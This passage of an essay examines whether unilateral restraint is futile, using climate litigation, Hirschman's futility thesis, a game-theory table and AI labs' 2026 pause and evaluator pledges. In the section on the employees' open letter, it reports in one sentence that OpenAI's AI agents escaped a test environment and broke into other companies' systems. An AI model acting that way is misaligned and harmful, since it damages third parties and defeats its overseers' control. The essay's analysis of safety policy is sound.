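Court filings, policies and speeches contain the reasons governments and companies give for saying that acting alone would achieve nothing, but they don't show how the people involved feel. A minister may be discouraged while the officials who drafted her statement are not. Nobody appears to have tested pseudo-inefficacy on officials or managers, so Västfjäll's question about organisations is still open.

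The nearest evidence concerns how officials respond to scale. *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (Toma and Bell, 2024) found that American federal officials' valuations of public programmes depended only weakly on facts such as how many people a programme would reach. Officials became more sensitive to these facts when they compared programmes side by side or used a tool for calculating impact. They seem to have some of the same trouble with numbers as other people, but the study doesn't show that they become less willing to help some people when they know of others they can't help.

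### One sentence, several possible reasons

Suppose an energy minister rejects a carbon tax, saying that her country produces only 1% of the world's emissions. She may feel that the effort is futile because the other 99% is so large, although a tonne saved at home does as much good as a tonne saved anywhere else. Or she may have made a strategic judgement that her country's steelmakers would move abroad and emit just as much there. Only evidence about steelmakers should change that judgement. Or she may oppose the tax because steelworkers vote for her party, and cite the 1% as a public justification because it sounds better.

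In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described the "futility thesis", the claim that a reform will have no noticeable effect on the problem. When European countries were extending the vote, for example, Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that a small elite would rule no matter who voted. Hirschman contrasted this with the "perversity thesis", the claim that a reform will make the problem worse. He pointed out that the two are hard to reconcile, since the first assumes that society barely responds to reform and the second that it responds strongly.

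Hirschman thought opponents of reform used such arguments so routinely that listeners should be suspicious, though he didn't think the arguments were always false. His contrast is useful for AI, where people say both that a pause by one company would change nothing and that it would hand the lead to somebody worse. If the pause changed nothing, it would harm only the company that paused.

An institution's actions when its rivals offer to join in are better evidence than its words. The table shows invented scores out of 10 that three companies might give to slowing down or racing against one rival.

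| Outcome | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the rival slows down | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Both race | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Only this company slows down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three companies will race if they expect their rival to race, and all three can truthfully say that slowing down alone would be bad for them. Company A would slow down voluntarily if it thought its rival had more than a 4 in 7 chance of slowing down too. Company B would break a voluntary agreement but would rather have a law requiring both companies to slow down than a race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI industry this way. Company C would oppose even the law, so its complaints about its rivals are an excuse.

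An institution can pass this test insincerely by setting a condition that it expects nobody to meet, or by adding a new condition when somebody meets the first. Even a sincere condition may be too vague to test. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never moved to 30%, but governments could always argue about whether other countries' commitments were comparable.

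An official discouraged by a feeling of futility would probably lose interest even in measures that work regardless of what other countries do, and lose more interest after a briefing on problems she can't affect. A ministry could test this by giving the briefing to half its staff, but it can't be detected from the minister's speeches.

### Small shares in court

Governments have argued in court that their share of a problem is too small to matter. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and Massachusetts and others sued. The EPA replied that its refusal added too little to global warming to give the state grounds to sue, particularly as growing emissions in China and India would probably cancel out any American cut. American transport then produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide.

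In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that governments rarely solve enormous problems in one step, and that cutting American emissions would slow the growth of global emissions whatever happened elsewhere. He also noted that American transport alone would rank as the world's third-largest emitter, after the European Union and China.

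Massachusetts had offered evidence that other countries would probably copy American standards once carmakers developed the technology. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, mocked this as a hope that somebody would invent something and China and India would adopt it at any price. He thought a court couldn't base a ruling on guesses about what independent governments would do.

The majority held that a small reduction in Massachusetts's risk was enough to let the state sue. It did not decide whether regulating cars was worth the cost, but it told the EPA to give reasons that the Clean Air Act allowed. Another of the agency's reasons for not regulating had been that acting alone might weaken the president's position in negotiations with developing countries. The Court held that the Act did not allow the EPA to refuse on this ground, but did not find the claim untrue. The EPA returned to the argument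 about size in 2025, when it moved to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. It argued that eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would have no measurable effect on the climate.

The Netherlands had a much smaller share, about 0.5% of global emissions. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court nevertheless upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, that the state cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court based this on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that each country is responsible for its part, and rejected the defence that the Dutch part was tiny for two reasons. First, the world can emit only so much more carbon dioxide before warming becomes dangerous, so every tonne saved leaves more room. Second, if courts accepted the defence, almost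 every country could use it.

The physical reason is sound because emissions add up. The incentive argument is weaker as a prediction, since a Dutch judgment doesn't bind Brazil. The incentive argument works best if judges elsewhere reason the same way, so the Dutch court's own contribution is fairly small.

Neither reason rules out the possibility that others will emit whatever one party saves. The Dutch state had also argued that other countries would use any emission permits the Netherlands saved under the European permit market. The Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected this in 2018 because it saw no good reason to assume that they would use them all. An Australian judge reasoned similarly in 2019, when the company Gloucester Resources argued that if it didn't dig a coal mine in New South Wales, steelmakers would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. The judge held that the company hadn't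 shown this, and upheld the refusal of permission. Both courts treated whether others would make up the difference as a question of fact, and expected the party making that claim to bring evidence.

The International Court of Justice reached a compatible conclusion in its unanimous July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that scientists can determine each state's contribution to global emissions, and that an injured state may hold one polluter responsible without pursuing all of them. But the injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between that polluter's wrongful conduct and the harm. The opinion isn't binding, and it doesn't settle how much a country with 0.5% of emissions would owe.

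The reasoning in these rulings applies less well to AI. A cut in emissions does some good however much other countries emit. But if the danger from AI comes from the first system that nobody can control, a company that declines to build that system may only change who builds it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this argument when it rewrote its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it published the first version in September 2023, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

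Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company sees the level of catastrophic risk as depending on every leading developer. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped to install safeguards while others carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and less responsible companies might take the lead. It also gave a reason that has less to do with rivals. The old policy had rewarded the company for not declaring that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

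The pause always had exceptions. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under that policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if others were lax, whereas now it starts with looser ones and will tighten them if others tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting its models against theft by hostile states has become a recommendation to the whole industry. The company still promises to keep the safeguards it already had, whatever its competitors do.

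Both versions are conditional, so the main change is what happens when nobody acts. Anthropic once needed evidence that a rival was lax before it could lower its own standards, but now it can lower them if its rivals do nothing.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", though it had always been able to revise the policy. Some commenters on the post disputed how conditional the original pledge had been. One quoted an earlier text that promised delays "if needed" and thought it would be odd to assume this had an unstated exception for when rivals weren't delaying.

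Williams and Freund object that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A report concluding that the risk is too high, followed by a product launch, won't have that effect. They also worry that companies which copied the old policy will now copy the retreat. Even so, they came to view the change more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcome the new policy's regular risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

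They also make a point that can be used to test a company's sincerity. A company that believes only collective action can solve the problem should be campaigning hard for regulation, and in early 2026 Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument implied it should. Karnofsky answered that sufficient regulation didn't look likely.

### An open letter and a matching pledge

That summer, people inside the companies asked for collective action themselves. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government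 to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

The signatories clearly thought something could be done. They wanted somebody to make a joint slowdown possible, as Company A or Company B would want. The companies' endorsements are weaker evidence, because the letter committed nobody to slowing down and Company C could have endorsed it without giving up much.

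On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

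The chance of replacement, *r* in the earlier formula, would be close to 1 if rivals filled the gap whenever a company held back. Here a rival announced that it would copy the restraint, so Anthropic's decision may have had a larger effect than its own evaluators could have. The older policy had also spread. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after 2023, and say these frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

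But a company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time without slowing down, and so does a rival that copies it. The matching pledge is therefore weak evidence about whether rivals would copy a long delay.

The two companies have also kept their promises to different degrees. In October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and broad access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and it doesn't give them access to customer data or the design of its models. Both companies had reportedly sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

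OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access, and they must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it hasn't approved. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

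It is also uncertain how much of this OpenAI did because of Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in late September, and that California sued the company over its safety failures the same week. The accord can't explain Altman's pledge, which came first, but it may explain why OpenAI acted on the pledge in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, fears that the company is quietly replacing a strong promise with a weaker one.

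### How far one company can delay the frontier

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was taking further steps on its own while asking Congress to bind everyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next generation of models. It wanted the time to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve their alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (also quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

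A simple model shows what such a delay can achieve. Suppose that a company leads its nearest rival by *L* weeks and delays by *d* weeks, and that the rival responds by delaying for *s* weeks. The world then gets the new capability later by

*D* = min(*d*, *L* + *s*)

If a company with a four-week lead delays by six weeks, the world gains only four weeks, because the rival gets there first. If the rival also waits two weeks, the world gains all six. A company that is already behind gains the world no time by waiting unless the leader slows down too. On this model, it makes sense for Anthropic to make a clear lead a condition of delaying and to want others to match its delay.

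In the model, only the date matters, but some of what Anthropic says it is doing doesn't depend on rivals. If thieves would otherwise steal its AI model, better security prevents that theft no matter how fast Google works.

Outsiders also cannot easily check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical blog Tech Trenches, says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. New Anthropic products came out on 9 November as usual. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, as a business risk. It accepts that there was some real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which will recover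 some of the lost time.

OpenAI has also acted without knowing what its rivals would do. It said the same day that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. After that summer's incidents, it had strong reasons of its own to pause. No other company appears to have announced a delay to match Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's second essay.

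### Whether restraint by one company does harm

The best argument against acting alone is that it could raise the total risk. Suppose two companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the more careful company stops, the risk falls to 5% only if the other company becomes no more dangerous. But the careful company's customers, investors and engineers may move to the other company, which may also lose a source of safety research and a competitor that made carelessness embarrassing. If the remaining company's risk rises above 9.75%, the careful company has made everyone less safe by stopping. It will also have used up a lead of weeks that might have mattered more later, when its models were more dangerous.

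For the argument to hold on the same figures, Anthropic would have to show that its absence would nearly double the risk from its rival. "Somebody else will build it anyway" isn't enough, because two companies building it can be more dangerous than one. Anthropic is also judging its own importance, and every company in the race can tell itself that it is the careful one.

A company that races also changes what other companies do. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic leads other companies both to race and to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade. Amodei had already argued that the copying is powerful. He writes that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon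 take an interest in it.

The claim that competitors readily imitate Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the case for dropping the pause, because if they do, restraint by Anthropic shouldn't be futile. Both claims could hold if companies copy practices that require little sacrifice and ignore those that require a lot, which is roughly what the record so far suggests. However, nobody has seen how competitors would respond to a large and lasting sacrifice, such as a leading company stopping for six months and saying why.

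Amodei's position on a full pause is harder to classify. He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, but also because of AI's benefits and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't. Only the first reason depends on rivals, and the promise to stop doesn't depend on them either. Mowshowitz therefore asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, rivals aren't his decisive objection to a pause, although they may still explain why Anthropic won't slow down further by itself.

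On a smaller scale, Anthropic will, on its own, wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, it wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. This is the offer Company A or Company B would make, and it commits Anthropic to little until a bill exists. If a bill with a 60-day wait reaches Congress, we will be able to see whether Anthropic's lobbyists defend the wait or try to shorten it.
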